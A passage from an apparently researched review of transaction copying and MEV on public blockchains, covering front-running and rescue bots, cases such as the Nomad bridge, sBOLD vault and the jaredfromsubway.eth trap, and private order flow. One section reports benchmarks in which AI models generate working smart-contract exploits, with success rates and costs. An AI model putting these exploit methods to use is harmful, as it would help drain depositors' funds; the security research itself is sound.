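A miner copying transactions for itself would not have to pay such bids. In the 2023 replay, its only costs are the gas its copy uses and the fee it gives up by leaving out the victim's transaction. Those costs are reasonable for a miner, but the result is a bad estimate for anyone who has to buy a place in the block.

Victims would also adapt, as they had done with caller locks. APE can't copy a strategy that is spread over several transactions, so a trader could split a trade into parts, at the risk of completing only some of them. Traders could also scramble their contracts' code, although better tools might eventually unscramble it. Qin and colleagues suggest both defences and point out that their replay assumes victims who don't know about APE.

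Of the 12 transactions in the Ethereum sample whose senders said they were rescuing money, 10 had gone to miners privately. The researchers think the senders may have wanted to avoid being copied, or just to get their transactions into a block sooner.

The replay totals are best read as an upper limit on what these particular copiers could have earned, because a real copier would have missed many of the transactions and paid much more for those it caught.

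### Copying a theft to stop it

A bot that copies a thief's transaction and gets its copy executed first can return the money to the victims. Qin and colleagues suggest that miners or validators could do this automatically, perhaps for a reward, but they don't work out how large the reward would need to be. The copied transaction would be the same whether its sender planned to return the money or keep it.

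Many smart contracts can't be repaired, so taking the money before an attacker does may be the only way to save it. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 past attacks, and only 153 of them involved a contract whose code its owners could replace. In the other cases, a warning would not have let anyone fix the contract.

Rescue bots that wait for a pending attack have had limited success. In Shou and colleagues' sample, they saved less than 31.5 million dollars, or 8.7% of the losses. The researchers therefore designed BACKRUNNER to look for warnings elsewhere in the public record.

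Attackers usually put a contract on the blockchain first and trigger it in a later transaction. In 50 of the 54 attacks, the gap between the two steps was at least a second, and sometimes it was days. BACKRUNNER examines each new contract to see whether it could be used to steal money. The contract often lacks details the attacker plans to supply later, such as how much to borrow, so the program tries different values until it finds some that work. It then uses its own version of the attack to move the money to an account the rescuers control.

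BACKRUNNER's other method starts after an attack has entered the ledger. Money may still be at risk then, because thieves often don't take everything at once and other contracts may reuse the flawed code. The program searches for similar contracts, adapts the attack to each one and tries to remove the money before a thief does.

Shou and colleagues tested both methods on the 54 past attacks. In 38 cases, BACKRUNNER produced a working rescue before the theft, for a total of 114 million dollars. In 33 cases, it could have saved a total of 296 million dollars after the first theft, or about 91% of what was at risk from later attacks. In two months of live use, it helped rescue more than 11.2 million dollars in 28 incidents.

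The live result is more convincing because BACKRUNNER had to compete with real attackers. The test on past attacks has the same weakness as the other replays, since attackers who knew about BACKRUNNER could change their methods. Some already used a method that would have defeated its early warning. In the attacks on Unizen and WOO, the attackers created their contract and carried out the theft in a single transaction, so there was no contract to read beforehand.

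Other thieves can also learn from a finished attack. Shou and colleagues report that the first theft from the exchange Curve Finance took $11 million and later attacks on similar contracts took more than $60 million. BACKRUNNER's second method has to act before other people who are reading the same ledger.

### AI models and the archive of past attacks

A copying bot needs someone else to find the opportunity first. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether AI models can find opportunities themselves by reading a contract's public code. Most of these tests are also replays, in which the model gets a private copy of the blockchain as it was before a real attack and succeeds if it can take money from the contract in the simulation.

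*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that gives a model six tools for studying contracts and trying out ideas. A1 succeeded in 17 of 27 cases in the VERITE benchmark. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a larger test that they developed in a project with the AI company Anthropic. Together, ten models produced working attacks on 207 of 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025.

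These models might have been remembering published accounts of the attacks, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended. Three models together succeeded on 19 of them, or 56%, and could have taken up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that money. The totals for the copiers also depend heavily on a few cases.

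The researchers also tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 2,849 recently created contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth 3,694 dollars in all. Running GPT-5 on every contract cost 3,476 dollars, or 1.22 dollars per contract, so an attacker would barely have made a profit. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a thief discovered it independently and took about 1,000 dollars.

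Results in early 2026 were harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on carrying out attacks, up from 33.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. EVMbench takes most of its flaws from public audit competitions, whose reports the models may have seen in training. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, therefore tested five agents on 22 real attacks that happened after the models' release. The agents had up to six hours for each attack, and none made a profit in any of the 110 attempts. In a separate test of identifying the flaws, the best agent found 13 of the 20 it was graded on.

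A stronger model soon did better. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a May 2026 test in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview 12 contracts from an updated SCONE-bench, all from attacks reported after the model's training data ended. With eight attempts at each contract, the model succeeded on all 12 and took 35 million dollars in simulation. Peng and colleagues tested different contracts, so the two results don't measure progress precisely, but they do show that the earlier failure was not a lasting limit on what AI models could do with public code.

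The attacks were also cheap to attempt. In CyberChainBench, published in June 2026, the best agent used GPT-5.5 and cost $2.39 per case. It captured an average of 43.7% of the original thief's profit, with each case capped at 100%. The same agent was less successful at repair, writing a fix that stopped the attack and kept the contract working in only 23.4% of the cases tested.

The public record of past attacks helped researchers build these tests. SCONE-bench and CyberChainBench both draw on DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of hundreds of attacks that volunteers have turned into programs anyone can run. It is less clear how much the record helped the models.

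Huang and colleagues compared the models' scores on attacks before 2025 with their scores on 86 later attacks, which the models could not have read about in training. When the models had to identify the flaw, they scored 12 to 16 percentage points lower on the later attacks. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, fell from 36.3% to 20.9%. Its score for carrying out the attacks fell much less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. The researchers think that public write-ups had helped the models recognise older flaws but were less useful for writing new attack code.

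That is plausible, although the later flaws may also have been harder to recognise. The comparison probably understates how much the record helps an attacker, because in the second task the researchers told the model what kind of flaw to look for and which function contained it. A published account of the attack would have supplied the same information. Peng and colleagues note that in EVMbench's own experiments, hints raised one agent's score for carrying out attacks from 65.2% to 95.7%.

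## Copying in live markets: exploits, interceptions and traps

In a live market, unlike in a replay, other bots can bid against a copying bot, and its targets can hide their trades or set traps. The documented cases differ most in who ended up with the money.

### Two rescues in 2020

In August 2020, a user of the exchange Uniswap asked for help after accidentally sending liquidity tokens, which represent a share of a pool's reserves, to the pool's own contract. Robinson and Konstantopoulos (2020), in *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, describe how they tried to recover the money, about $12,000. Robinson had realised that anyone who called a certain function on the contract would receive it.

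The money had been sitting in public for about eight hours, and nobody had taken it. The rescuers expected trouble only when they tried to collect it, because a bot could copy their pending transaction. So they split the rescue into two transactions. The first would switch on a special contract, and the second would use it to collect the money. If both went into the same block, a bot that copied only the second would get nothing.

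The service relaying the rescuers' transactions rejected the second one because it would have failed if run at that moment. In their hurry, they let the first transaction enter a block alone. When they sent the second, a bot copied the step that released the money and took all of it.

The finished ledger had exposed this money to everyone for hours without any bot finding it. The pending transaction revealed it within seconds, because a copier doesn't have to search for an opportunity that somebody else is already using.

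A much larger rescue followed within three weeks. In *Escaping the Dark Forest*, the pseudonymous security researcher samczsun describes finding a flaw in a contract that held more than $9.6 million. The contract was run by Lien Finance, whose developers were anonymous. The rescuers could use the flaw to withdraw the money themselves, but they knew from Robinson and Konstantopoulos's post that a bot might copy them. If they instead asked Lien to warn its users publicly, thieves would learn where to look.

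On 15 September 2020, they sent the rescue transaction directly to a mining pool, a group of miners who work together and share the rewards. The pool put it in a block without first showing it to the rest of the network, and the money went back to Lien's team.

The secret rescue protected about 800 times as much money as the failed one had tried to save. But the rescuers needed contacts at a mining pool, and they had to trust the pool not to copy their transaction, which it could read before anyone else.

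### The crowd at the Nomad bridge

On 1 August 2022, people copied an attack on the Nomad bridge by hand. A bridge holds assets on one blockchain while their owners use matching tokens on another. Nomad's contracts were supposed to release assets only after checking proof that a withdrawal was genuine, but a routine upgrade had accidentally made them accept withdrawals without proof.

After the first thefts, anyone could find a successful transaction in the ledger, replace the recipient's address with their own and send it again, without understanding the flaw. The address swapping in the replay experiments works the same way. The thefts spread to hundreds of addresses, and the bridge lost about $190 million within hours.

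Analysts at the exchange Coinbase classified 88% of the addresses as copycats and estimated that these copycats took about $88 million. Some people had taken money to protect it from thieves. Nomad offered a 10% reward for returned funds and got back more than $30 million, less than a fifth of the total.

The two rescues of 2020 depended on what others could see while a transaction was pending. At Nomad, the same attack kept working until the money ran out, so people could copy finished transactions. The first thieves would therefore have gained little by using a private channel. Hundreds of people stole in public despite the permanent record, although it may have led some of them to give the money back.

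### The sBOLD vault in numbers

By November 2026, bots could do the same thing in minutes. The asset manager K3 Capital ran a vault called sBOLD, a smart contract that pooled deposits of BOLD, a dollar-linked token, and gave depositors shares in return. On 18 November, attackers and bots that copied them emptied the vault.

CoinLab's *K3 Capital sBOLD hack* (2026) summarises a reconstruction of the attack by Bitquery, a firm that analyses blockchain records. The vault priced its shares from the assets it held, but it ignored collateral held in a token version of ETH when the amount was below a set threshold. An attacker could buy underpriced shares, convert the ignored collateral into BOLD, which the vault did count, and redeem the shares at the higher price. The attackers repeated this with flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, so they needed little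 money of their own.

The drain lasted from 7:25:23 to 7:33:35 a.m. New York time. Bitquery counted 97 transactions in those 8 minutes and 12 seconds, long enough for about 41 Ethereum blocks. The vault lost an average of nearly $7,000 a second.

Radar Digital's *Ethereum* (2026) gives Bitquery's account of where the money went:

| | Millions of dollars | Share of the total taken |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the vault | 3.42 | 100% |
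| Withdrawn by the main copying bot | 1.91 | 56% |
| Received by the first attacker's wallet and another that it had funded | 0.52 | 15% |
| Paid by all the bots for priority | 1.78 | 52% |

The last three amounts add up to more than the total because the bots paid for priority out of what they took. If all $1.78 million came from the vault's money, the attackers and copiers together kept about $1.64 million, or 48%.

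The main copier's share of these payments is uncertain. According to Radar Digital, it spent much of its $1.91 million on priority. If it had made all the payments itself, it would have kept about $130,000, but it probably kept more because other bots were bidding too. In one block, the payments reached 44 ETH, about $77,000 at that day's price.

The money went first to builders, who together received more than three times as much as the original attacker. K3 Capital later reported that nearly all of this money had gone on to the recipients of validator fees, and Radar Digital found no evidence that the builders had deliberately taken part. So about half of the depositors' losses went to people whose only role was running the network.

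In the 2023 replay by Qin and colleagues, nobody bid against the copier. A replay on those terms could have credited one copier with nearly all of the $3.42 million, but in the live case, priority payments used up 52% of the money taken. An ordinary bot's profit on a successful copy depends mainly on how many others are copying at the same time.

### Watching without stopping it

The security firm Blockaid announced the sBOLD attack at 7:50, about 16 minutes after the main drain ended. K3 Capital announced at 8:08 that it had paused the contracts. Molly White, who keeps a public list of cryptocurrency failures, puts the delay at 40 minutes from the first transactions, "well after the money was gone".

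The bots and the security firms could all read the ledger, but the bots were faster because they could act on a profitable transaction without any analysis of why it worked. K3 Capital, by contrast, had to confirm that something was wrong and decide to shut down its own product.

Finding the cause took longer still. CoinLab's *K3 Capital pauses sBOLD after exploit drains about $3.42M* (2026) notes that Blockaid counted about 34 transactions in its first alert, while Bitquery later counted 97. Blockaid also said that the attackers had liquidated a loan of their own, but Bitquery found no such liquidations. K3 Capital blamed poor management of permissions when the vault converted tokens, while Bitquery emphasised the faulty share price. These may be two descriptions of the same flaw, but Bitquery had not checked which version of the source code K3 Capital was using.

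The firms' loss estimates were almost identical, at $3.42 million and $3.43 million. Transfers on a public ledger are comparatively easy to add up, but analysts who agree on the total can still disagree about how the attack worked.

K3 Capital offered a reward of 15% of any money returned and said it would share what it recovered among depositors. By midday on 18 November, Bitquery had traced some of the money to THORChain and Maya Protocol, two services for moving assets between blockchains, but hadn't identified all the recipients.

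### When a builder gets there first

A copier can also take stolen money before the thief does, and the victims then have to hope that the copier returns it. In January 2026, somebody tried to steal about $4 million from Makina, a service that invests deposits through smart contracts. CryptoSlate reports that an address belonging to a block builder front-ran the theft. The thief's transaction failed, and most of the money went to two addresses associated with the builder.

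For Makina's users, this was better than losing the money to a thief. But the builder could now decide whether to return it, how soon and for what reward. CryptoSlate argues that builders and bots are becoming an emergency service because of their position in the system, and that nobody planned this role or set its terms.

A builder can copy honest traders in the same way. nuconstruct's *Builders' Defection and Incentive Compatibility* points out that a builder sees every bid searchers send it, and the full contents of their transactions, before it assembles a block. It can promise to honour the winning bid and then copy the trade. Searchers who notice can take their business elsewhere, but the prospect of this deters only a builder that cares enough about future income.

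The rescuers of 2020 took the same risk with their mining pool. Sending a transaction privately hides it from most potential copiers, but the recipient could still copy it and also chooses what goes into the block.

### A trap for the best-known sandwich bot

On 20 June 2026, somebody stole from the trading bot jaredfromsubway.eth by exploiting the way it traded. The bot had been carrying out sandwich attacks on Ethereum since early 2023 and was probably the best-known of its kind. Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* (2026) cites an estimate that it carried out 70% of sandwich attacks on the network.

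The theft relied on token approvals. A smart contract can take tokens from an account only with the account's permission, and only up to a set amount. Trading bots grant these permissions constantly, because exchanges need them to collect payment. An unused permission stays open until the account's owner cancels it.

*MEV Is a Trap and the Smartest Bots Are the Prey*, an essay on Flashbots' forum, explains why this is dangerous. A bot's trade runs code from the exchange and the tokens involved. Anyone can create tokens and exchanges, so an attacker can get a bot to run the attacker's code by offering a trade that looks profitable.

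CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* (2026) reconstructs how the trap worked. The attacker created 131 fake tokens, some posing as versions of WETH, which is ETH in token form. The bot could exchange real WETH for fake WETH one for one. In one pool, fake WETH traded for another fake token at about one to one, and in a second pool that token sold for about 1.35 real WETH.

The bot found this price difference and tried a tiny trade. It converted about 0.0074 WETH, bought the fake token and sold it for about 0.0086 WETH. CertiK puts the bot's profit on the whole transaction at 0.0024 WETH, or about four dollars. The fake token's contract collected the payment normally, so the trade left no permission open.

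Nearly a day later, the attacker changed how the fake tokens behaved. It began front-running the bot, as the bot did to other traders, by paying to have its own transactions executed just before the bot's. Each of these transactions made the fake token's contract accept the bot's trade without collecting the payment. The bot recorded another profit, and its permission to spend real WETH stayed open.

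Blockaid counted 423 approvals that the bot granted in 42 transactions, with the amount per contract rising from about 0.007 WETH to 92.16 WETH. The attacker then used the open approvals in a single transaction to take 1,474.58 WETH and about $4.9 million in two dollar-linked tokens. Sixteen approvals of 92.16 WETH each account for all of the WETH taken.

### Was it $7.5 million or $15 million?

Most accounts put the loss at about $7.5 million, but Antipov (2026), in *Главный криптопаразит попал в ловушку*, gives more than $15 million. The ledger supports the lower figure, since CertiK's amounts for the three assets add up to $7.47 million.

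Antipov's figure links to a post on X from an account that used the bot's name. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports that this account had changed its username eight times and had a history of promoting tokens. Several analysts thought the account was an impersonator. Whoever ran it was also offering a $1 million reward and asking people with information to get in touch privately. No security firm had traced a loss above about $7.5 million.

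CertiK traced 3,000 ETH from the attacker to Tornado Cash, a service that mixes deposits to hide where they came from. The attacker exchanged another 1,422 ETH for about $2.44 million of a dollar-linked token. Blockaid reports that nobody recovered any of the funds, so the traders whom the bot had sandwiched over the years got nothing.

The trap exploited the notorious sandwich bot's failure to cancel permissions, so the bot's large loss was not discipline for its sandwich attacks. Cancelling the permissions would have kept it safe, and a harmless arbitrage bot that also left them in place could have lost just as much. Blockaid makes this last point to advertise a product that checks transactions before a trader signs them, but the point is correct.

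The public ledger probably made the trap easier to design. Years of completed trades showed what kinds of opportunities the bot pursued, and the small test trade would have shown the attacker how it handled permissions. The bot had also shown that it would pursue even very small trades. The Block reports that in May, a month earlier, it committed more than $1.14 million to sandwich a trade worth a few dollars by Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders. None of this proves how the attacker studied the bot, and a trap that offers easy profit may catch bots that nobody has studied.

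An earlier scheme, in April 2023, also used bait and cost sandwich bots about $25 million. Blockworks (2023) reported that the relay software exploited in the scheme was quickly repaired. In November 2026, a judge acquitted the two brothers accused of the scheme, according to *Judge Acquits Brothers in $25M Ethereum MEV Exploit Case* (Thompson, 2026).

### Following a wallet, and trading against it

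People also copy ordinary trades. In copy trading, a person or bot watches a successful wallet and repeats its purchases. The wallet's owner can't prevent this on a public ledger, but may be able to profit from it.

The pool in the sandwich example holds 1,000 ETH and 1,000,000 tokens and charges no fee. If a wallet with a good reputation spends 20 ETH there, it receives 19,608 tokens. A follower that immediately spends another 20 ETH gets only 18,854 tokens, because the first purchase has raised the price. If the leader then sells, it receives 20.78 ETH, a gain of 0.78 ETH. The follower's tokens would then sell for only 19.22 ETH, a loss equal to the leader's gain.

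This has the same structure as a sandwich attack, except that the victim's order doesn't exist until the attacker makes the first trade. The leader doesn't need to see the follower's order while it is pending, or to know anything about the follower except that it will copy. The token may also keep rising for other reasons, in which case both can make money.

A trader who wants to avoid followers can split trades between several addresses. During the 2024 US presidential election, a French trader won about $85 million on Polymarket, a betting site where anyone can see each wallet's positions. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that other traders had stopped offering him good prices when they saw his account buying, so he opened more accounts to disguise his purchases.

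Rivals can attack publicly visible positions as well as copy them. Hyperliquid is a blockchain-based exchange where traders use borrowed money to bet on prices. It shows each account's bets, so others can work out the price at which the exchange would forcibly close them. In March 2025, one trader bet several hundred million dollars that bitcoin would fall. Another trader publicly recruited people to push the price up far enough to force the bet to close. The price came close, but the first trader added collateral and later closed the bet with a profit of about $9 million.

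Traders can also exploit a platform's rules. Hyperliquid has a user-funded vault that takes over losing bets when traders can't cover them. In November 2025, somebody built up large bets on a token called POPCAT and supported its price with a big buy order, then withdrew the order. The price fell, and the vault took over the bets and lost about $4.9 million. Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2025) treated that month's loss at Hyperliquid as a failure of market structure, in contrast to a rounding error in the code of another service, Balancer, that had cost $128 million.

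The apparent attacker also lost about $3 million of collateral, so their aim is unclear, unless they profited from bets placed elsewhere. The hunters in the first Hyperliquid case failed too, so neither case is evidence that hunting visible positions is usually profitable.

### The cases nobody writes up

Even a precise figure in a case report may be wrong. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, another post on Flashbots' forum, examines a sandwich attack that a public blockchain explorer had valued at $2.36 million. The two victims lost about $113 in total. One spent tokens worth $625 and lost about $13. The other paid about $100 for a token with no reliable price, and the post counts all of that as lost.

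The rest came from an absurd valuation of an obscure token, although every entry in the ledger was correct. The bot had traded a ten-billionth of a token for about 50 cents, which implies a price of about $5 billion per token. It was left with 0.000473 of a token, which would be worth about $2.36 million at that price.

A harder problem is that the well-known cases are the ones somebody chose to write about. The failed rescue of 2020 involved only $12,000, and people know about it because the rescuers wrote a memorable account. Somebody who rescues money through a private channel may not want to publicize the flaw, especially if similar contracts are still at risk. The operator of a bot that earns a few dollars at a time by copying also has good reason to keep quiet. The bot's trades are in the ledger, but nobody will write about them unless they stand out.

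Nobody can work out a success rate from the famous cases either. Shou and colleagues came closer by starting with a list of attacks and checking which had been visible beforehand, but their list contains only attacks that somebody had noticed. Traps are even harder to count, because failed traps look like worthless tokens that nobody wanted. If jaredfromsubway.eth had cancelled its unused permissions, the 131 fake tokens would still be on the ledger, and probably nobody would have looked at them.

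## What changed when bots could hide their pending trades

In 2021, trading bots on Ethereum began sending their trades through private channels. Researchers can compare how bots behaved before then, when everyone could see their pending trades, with how they behaved afterwards. The comparison is rough because Ethereum also revised its fee rules in August 2021 and replaced miners with validators in September 2022, and trading volume rose and fell throughout.

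### From open bids to sealed bids

Flashbots opened its private channel in January 2021. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (Weintraub, Torres and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked. A searcher's bot still watched the public mempool for opportunities. When it found one, it sent Flashbots' relay a bundle of transactions and a payment for the miner. The relay forwarded the bundle to miners that Flashbots had approved, and each miner chose the bundles that paid best. A miner had to run a bundle exactly as the searcher arranged it or leave it out, and Flashbots could permanently ban any miner that broke this rule.

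Searchers could no longer see each other's bids, so each had to guess how much would win. But losing became cheap, because a losing bundle never entered a block, whereas the losing bot in the Free Coin auction had paid gas for a failed transaction. *Battle of the Bots* (Lehar and Parlour, 2023) adds that searchers typically paid the miner with a transfer inside the trade, so the miner received nothing unless the trade succeeded.

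By May 2021, miners with 97.6% of Ethereum's computing power were using Flashbots. When validators replaced miners in 2022, MEV-Boost gave builders the job of choosing and ordering bundles. Searchers now send sealed bids to builders. The builders then compete for the block in an open auction (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026, *Open vs. Sealed*), so the bidding among these few specialised companies is still visible.

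| | Public mempool | Flashbots, from 2021 | MEV-Boost, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the trades | Miner | Miner | Builder |
| Who sees a bot's pending trade and its bid | Everyone | Flashbots and approved miners | Builders that receive the bundle |
| What a losing bot pays | Gas for a failed transaction | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| What everyone sees afterwards | The completed block | The completed block | The completed block |

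The completed block still contained the winning bot's trades and its payment to the miner. The payment was harder to find, because many websites for reading the ledger don't show transfers made inside a transaction. Lehar and Parlour had to rerun old transactions on their own node to find these transfers. Flashbots also published a list of completed bundles, which made much of the research on this period possible. Two rival channels, Taichi and Eden, did not publish which transactions came through them.

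### Who gained

Sandwich bots were among the first to hide their pending trades. Weintraub and colleagues found 99,928 sandwich attacks between November 2021 and March 2022. The attackers used Flashbots for 81% of them, other private channels for 13% and the public mempool for 5.6%. Their victims were still trading in public. Weintraub and colleagues looked for victims only in the public mempool, because they believed that nobody could front-run a private trade. In this period, private channels were therefore protecting attackers from copying and from rival bids.

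Even so, miners took most of the gains. Over a longer period, from May 2020 to March 2022, miners earned an average of 0.125 ETH from a sandwich sent through Flashbots and 0.048 ETH from one sent without it. Searchers averaged 0.02 ETH with Flashbots and 0.13 ETH without it. If these averages cover the same attacks, the miner's share was about 86% with Flashbots and about 27% without it.

This fits the model by Daian and colleagues, in which sealed bids give the miner nearly everything. But Flashbots also made it easier to run a bot, and competition from more bots would push up bids even if the bids were public.

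Later figures suggest that the number of rivals strongly affects how much of its takings a bot gives up. *Open vs. Sealed* covers 2.2 million trades from September 2024 to August 2025, with 168.5 million dollars at stake. All the bots bid in sealed auctions, but sandwich bots gave up an average of 95% of their takings, compared with 67% for bots doing simple arbitrage and 68% for bots liquidating loans. Adadurov and colleagues think the difference arises because many bots can carry out a sandwich, while the other trades need more specialised equipment.

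Other Ethereum users may also have benefited. Gas prices fell steeply in April 2021, and Weintraub and colleagues suggest that bots stopped driving up the price of ordinary transactions once they had their own auction. They infer this from the timing, and prices rose again from September. A theoretical analysis by Qin and colleagues had concluded that Flashbots would not reduce congestion.

### Paying not to be copied

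Lehar and Parlour modeled why an arbitrage bot would pay for a private route. In their model, an arbitrageur works to find a trade worth *R*, and someone watching the mempool copies it with probability *e*. An arbitrageur who submits the trade publicly expects to lose *e* × *R* to copying, and so puts less work into searching.

What a private route costs depends on whether the miner also copies trades. If it doesn't, the arbitrageurs leave the public mempool, nobody has a reason to watch it any more, and the private route costs no more than the ordinary fee, *f*. A miner that does copy trades can charge

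*f* + *e* × *R*,

which is what the arbitrageur would expect to give up in public.

Lehar and Parlour's charts use a trade worth 40. With their other values and a one-in-four chance that an arbitrageur turns up, the formulas give a 34% chance of being copied, an ordinary fee of 11.4 and a price of 24.9 for submitting the trade privately. The miner is charging extra for not copying the trade. It has to keep watching the public mempool to make its threat to copy trades credible, even though the arbitrageurs have left.

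The January 2023 draft, which is marked preliminary, contradicts itself on whether a private market benefits ordinary users. It says in one place that they pay the lowest fees when a private market exists, and in another that they pay least without one. Slides for a later version include only the first claim. Both versions find that arbitrageurs search less when a miner that copies trades runs the private market. This is a drawback because decentralised exchanges rely on arbitrage to correct their prices.

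The draft estimates that bots paid miners an average of $1,069,417 a day after 1 April 2021. The slides by Lehar and Parlour put the average at $2,302,641 a day, or about $1.76 billion in all, based on Flashbots' own list of 8,048,889 bundles from February 2021 to March 2023. That total was 15.3% of miners' revenue.

According to the draft, around three quarters of the money came from "good" bots, which do useful work such as arbitrage and liquidations. The draft counts a bot as good if it trades in a single transaction, since a sandwich has three. This rule would also count a bot that copied somebody else's arbitrage, so the true share may be lower.

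### Would open bids have been better?

Adadurov and colleagues compare five kinds of auction in *Open vs. Sealed*. If each bot's valuation of a trade is independent of the others', all five raise the same amount on average. In practice, bots looking at the same price gap will value it similarly. An open auction with rising bids then raises more for the builder than the sealed-bid auction that builders use, in which the winner pays what it bid.

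If the correlation between what the bidders know is 0.5, the open auction raises 27.7% more with two bidders, 17.2% more with five and 14.0% more with ten. The researchers estimate the difference at 10 to 18 million dollars on the year's payments.

Despite the paper's title, this advantage comes from the payment rule rather than from the bids being visible. Bots that have to pay their own bid will bid less than the trade is worth to them, so the builder earns less. In the same model, a sealed auction raises exactly as much as the open one if the winner pays the second-highest bid.

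The result also doesn't justify returning to priority gas auctions. Losing bidders had to pay in those auctions, and bots that could watch each other may have learned to bid less aggressively, which the model doesn't account for. Any extra revenue would go to builders at the searchers' expense, and a sandwiched trader would lose the same amount either way.

A more serious problem with sealed bids is that the builder can read them. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) models a builder that sometimes copies the winning trade and drops the original. The searcher then pays nothing and earns nothing. The searcher can prevent this by bidding at least as much as the copy would be worth to the builder.

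Suppose an arbitrage trade is worth 100, a bid of 45 would normally win, and the builder could capture 74 by copying it. The searcher keeps 55 if it bids 45 and the builder is honest. If it bids 74, copying is pointless and it keeps 26 for certain. The safe bid is better whenever the chance of copying is above

(74 − 45) ÷ (100 − 45) = 53%.

Builders could therefore profit from a reputation for cheating, because searchers would pay more to be safe.

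The study estimates that builders could have made another 49.4 million dollars by copying the bots' trades, on top of the 101.3 million they received in payments. Almost half of this would have come from simple arbitrage. Sandwiches would have added only 7.3 million, because sandwich bots already paid out nearly everything they earned.

This estimate measures the incentive for builders to copy trades, and the study doesn't report that any builder did so. The 74% figure for arbitrage is the level at which bids stop rising as trades get larger. The researchers assume that searchers stop there because bidding that much is enough to deter copying, but ordinary competition could produce the same pattern. The total also depends heavily on a few very large trades. Arbitrage bots paid 67% of the value of an average trade but only about 35% of the value of all their trades combined.

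Adadurov and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from showing a builder a trade's contents while the builder can still act on them. Delayed or combined information about the bidding may be safer. They also expect disclosure to be less risky in crowded markets than in markets with few bidders, where copying a single trade can be worth thousands of dollars.

### Most trades go private, and three builders make most blocks

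Ordinary traders have followed the bots into private channels. The public mempool carried 60% of trades on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges in mid-2023 and less than 20% by mid-2026, according to Heimbach and colleagues. The private share of all transactions is lower, probably because a plain payment gives a front-runner nothing to exploit. *Expanding Mempool Perspectives*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, reported that this share was around 35% and had been stable since June 2024.

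Very few builders receive these trades. Rated's *PBS Landscape* showed that over about one day in mid-2026, the builder Titan built 50.6% of blocks, BuilderNet 29.9% and Quasar 15.5%. BuilderNet is a network of several builders that share the transactions they receive. One of them is Beaverbuild, which was previously one of the two largest builders, according to Coin Metrics' *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum*. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) calls Titan and Beaverbuild dominant because each has at some point held more than half the market.

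Private trades help large builders stay large, because a builder that receives more of them can assemble more valuable blocks, outbid its rivals and attract still more trades. *Information and Market Power in DeFi Intermediation* (Azar, Casillas and Farboodi, 2024), a study for the New York Federal Reserve, found that a 1% increase in the value of private information raised builders' share of the profit by 0.57%.

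Titan's share of the profit seems to be even larger than its share of blocks. The investment firm Greenfield estimates that Titan takes 80 to 85% of what builders earn. Greenfield also reports that the notorious sandwich bot jaredfromsubway.eth had a deal with Beaverbuild and largely switched to Titan after Beaverbuild joined BuilderNet. A bot like this is a valuable customer for a builder. Greenfield knows this market well, but *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) discloses that the firm has invested in Titan's parent company.

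### Did hiding protect traders?

On Ethereum, hiding pending trades protected most of them from sandwich attacks. Heimbach and colleagues found about 1.79 million sandwich attacks on public trades in the three years to June 2026, but only 30,607 on private ones. The attacks on private trades came from seven bots, which probably all belonged to one operator. These bots usually couldn't place their trades right next to the victim's, and 8.1% of their attacks lost money before fees, compared with 1.1% of attacks on public trades.

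Better evidence comes from accidents that expose private trades. The network occasionally discards a newly published block, usually because it arrived late. The block's transactions then have to wait for another block, but by then anyone can read them. Heimbach and colleagues found 56,730 private trades in discarded blocks, and bots later sandwiched 2,875 of them, or about one in 20. None of the 2,875 had been sandwiched in the discarded block.

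Some of the trades exposed in these accidents also reappeared in the public mempool, where many bots found them. Attackers then paid 76% of their gross profit in fees, and the median attack made one cent. If only the discarded block had revealed the trade, they paid 11% in fees and the median profit was $37. When more bots could see a trade, more of the attackers' profit went to whoever controlled the block, but the victims still lost money.

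Base and Arbitrum have never had public mempools. They are layer-2 networks, which run on top of Ethereum to make transactions cheaper. Each has a single operator, called a sequencer, that receives and orders all pending transactions. Over the three years, the study found no persistent sandwich bots on Arbitrum and only 1,889 attacks on Base.

A software fault made 202 of the attacks on Base possible. It exposed pending transactions for about two weeks in August 2023, and one bot sandwiched them with a 99% success rate.

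Another bot on Base seems to have attacked trades without seeing them while they were pending. Three wallets were buying a different token at intervals of roughly two minutes, each time with a similar amount of ETH. The bot bought just before the next purchase was due and sold just after it. This pattern was visible in the wallets' completed trades, so hiding the pending ones did not protect them. However, the bot had to guess, and only 51% of its 239 attacks succeeded.

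The results were much worse on Solana. Its software sends each transaction directly to the validators that will produce the next few blocks, which keeps trades out of public view but leaves them visible to insiders. Heimbach and colleagues found 28.0 million sandwich attacks there, worth 383 million dollars before fees.

At first, the company Jito offered searchers a feed of transactions on their way to participating validators. Each transaction was held for up to 200 milliseconds. Attacks peaked at 125,169 a day just before Jito closed the feed in March 2024. They then fell sharply but still averaged about 46,000 a day from June 2024 to February 2025.

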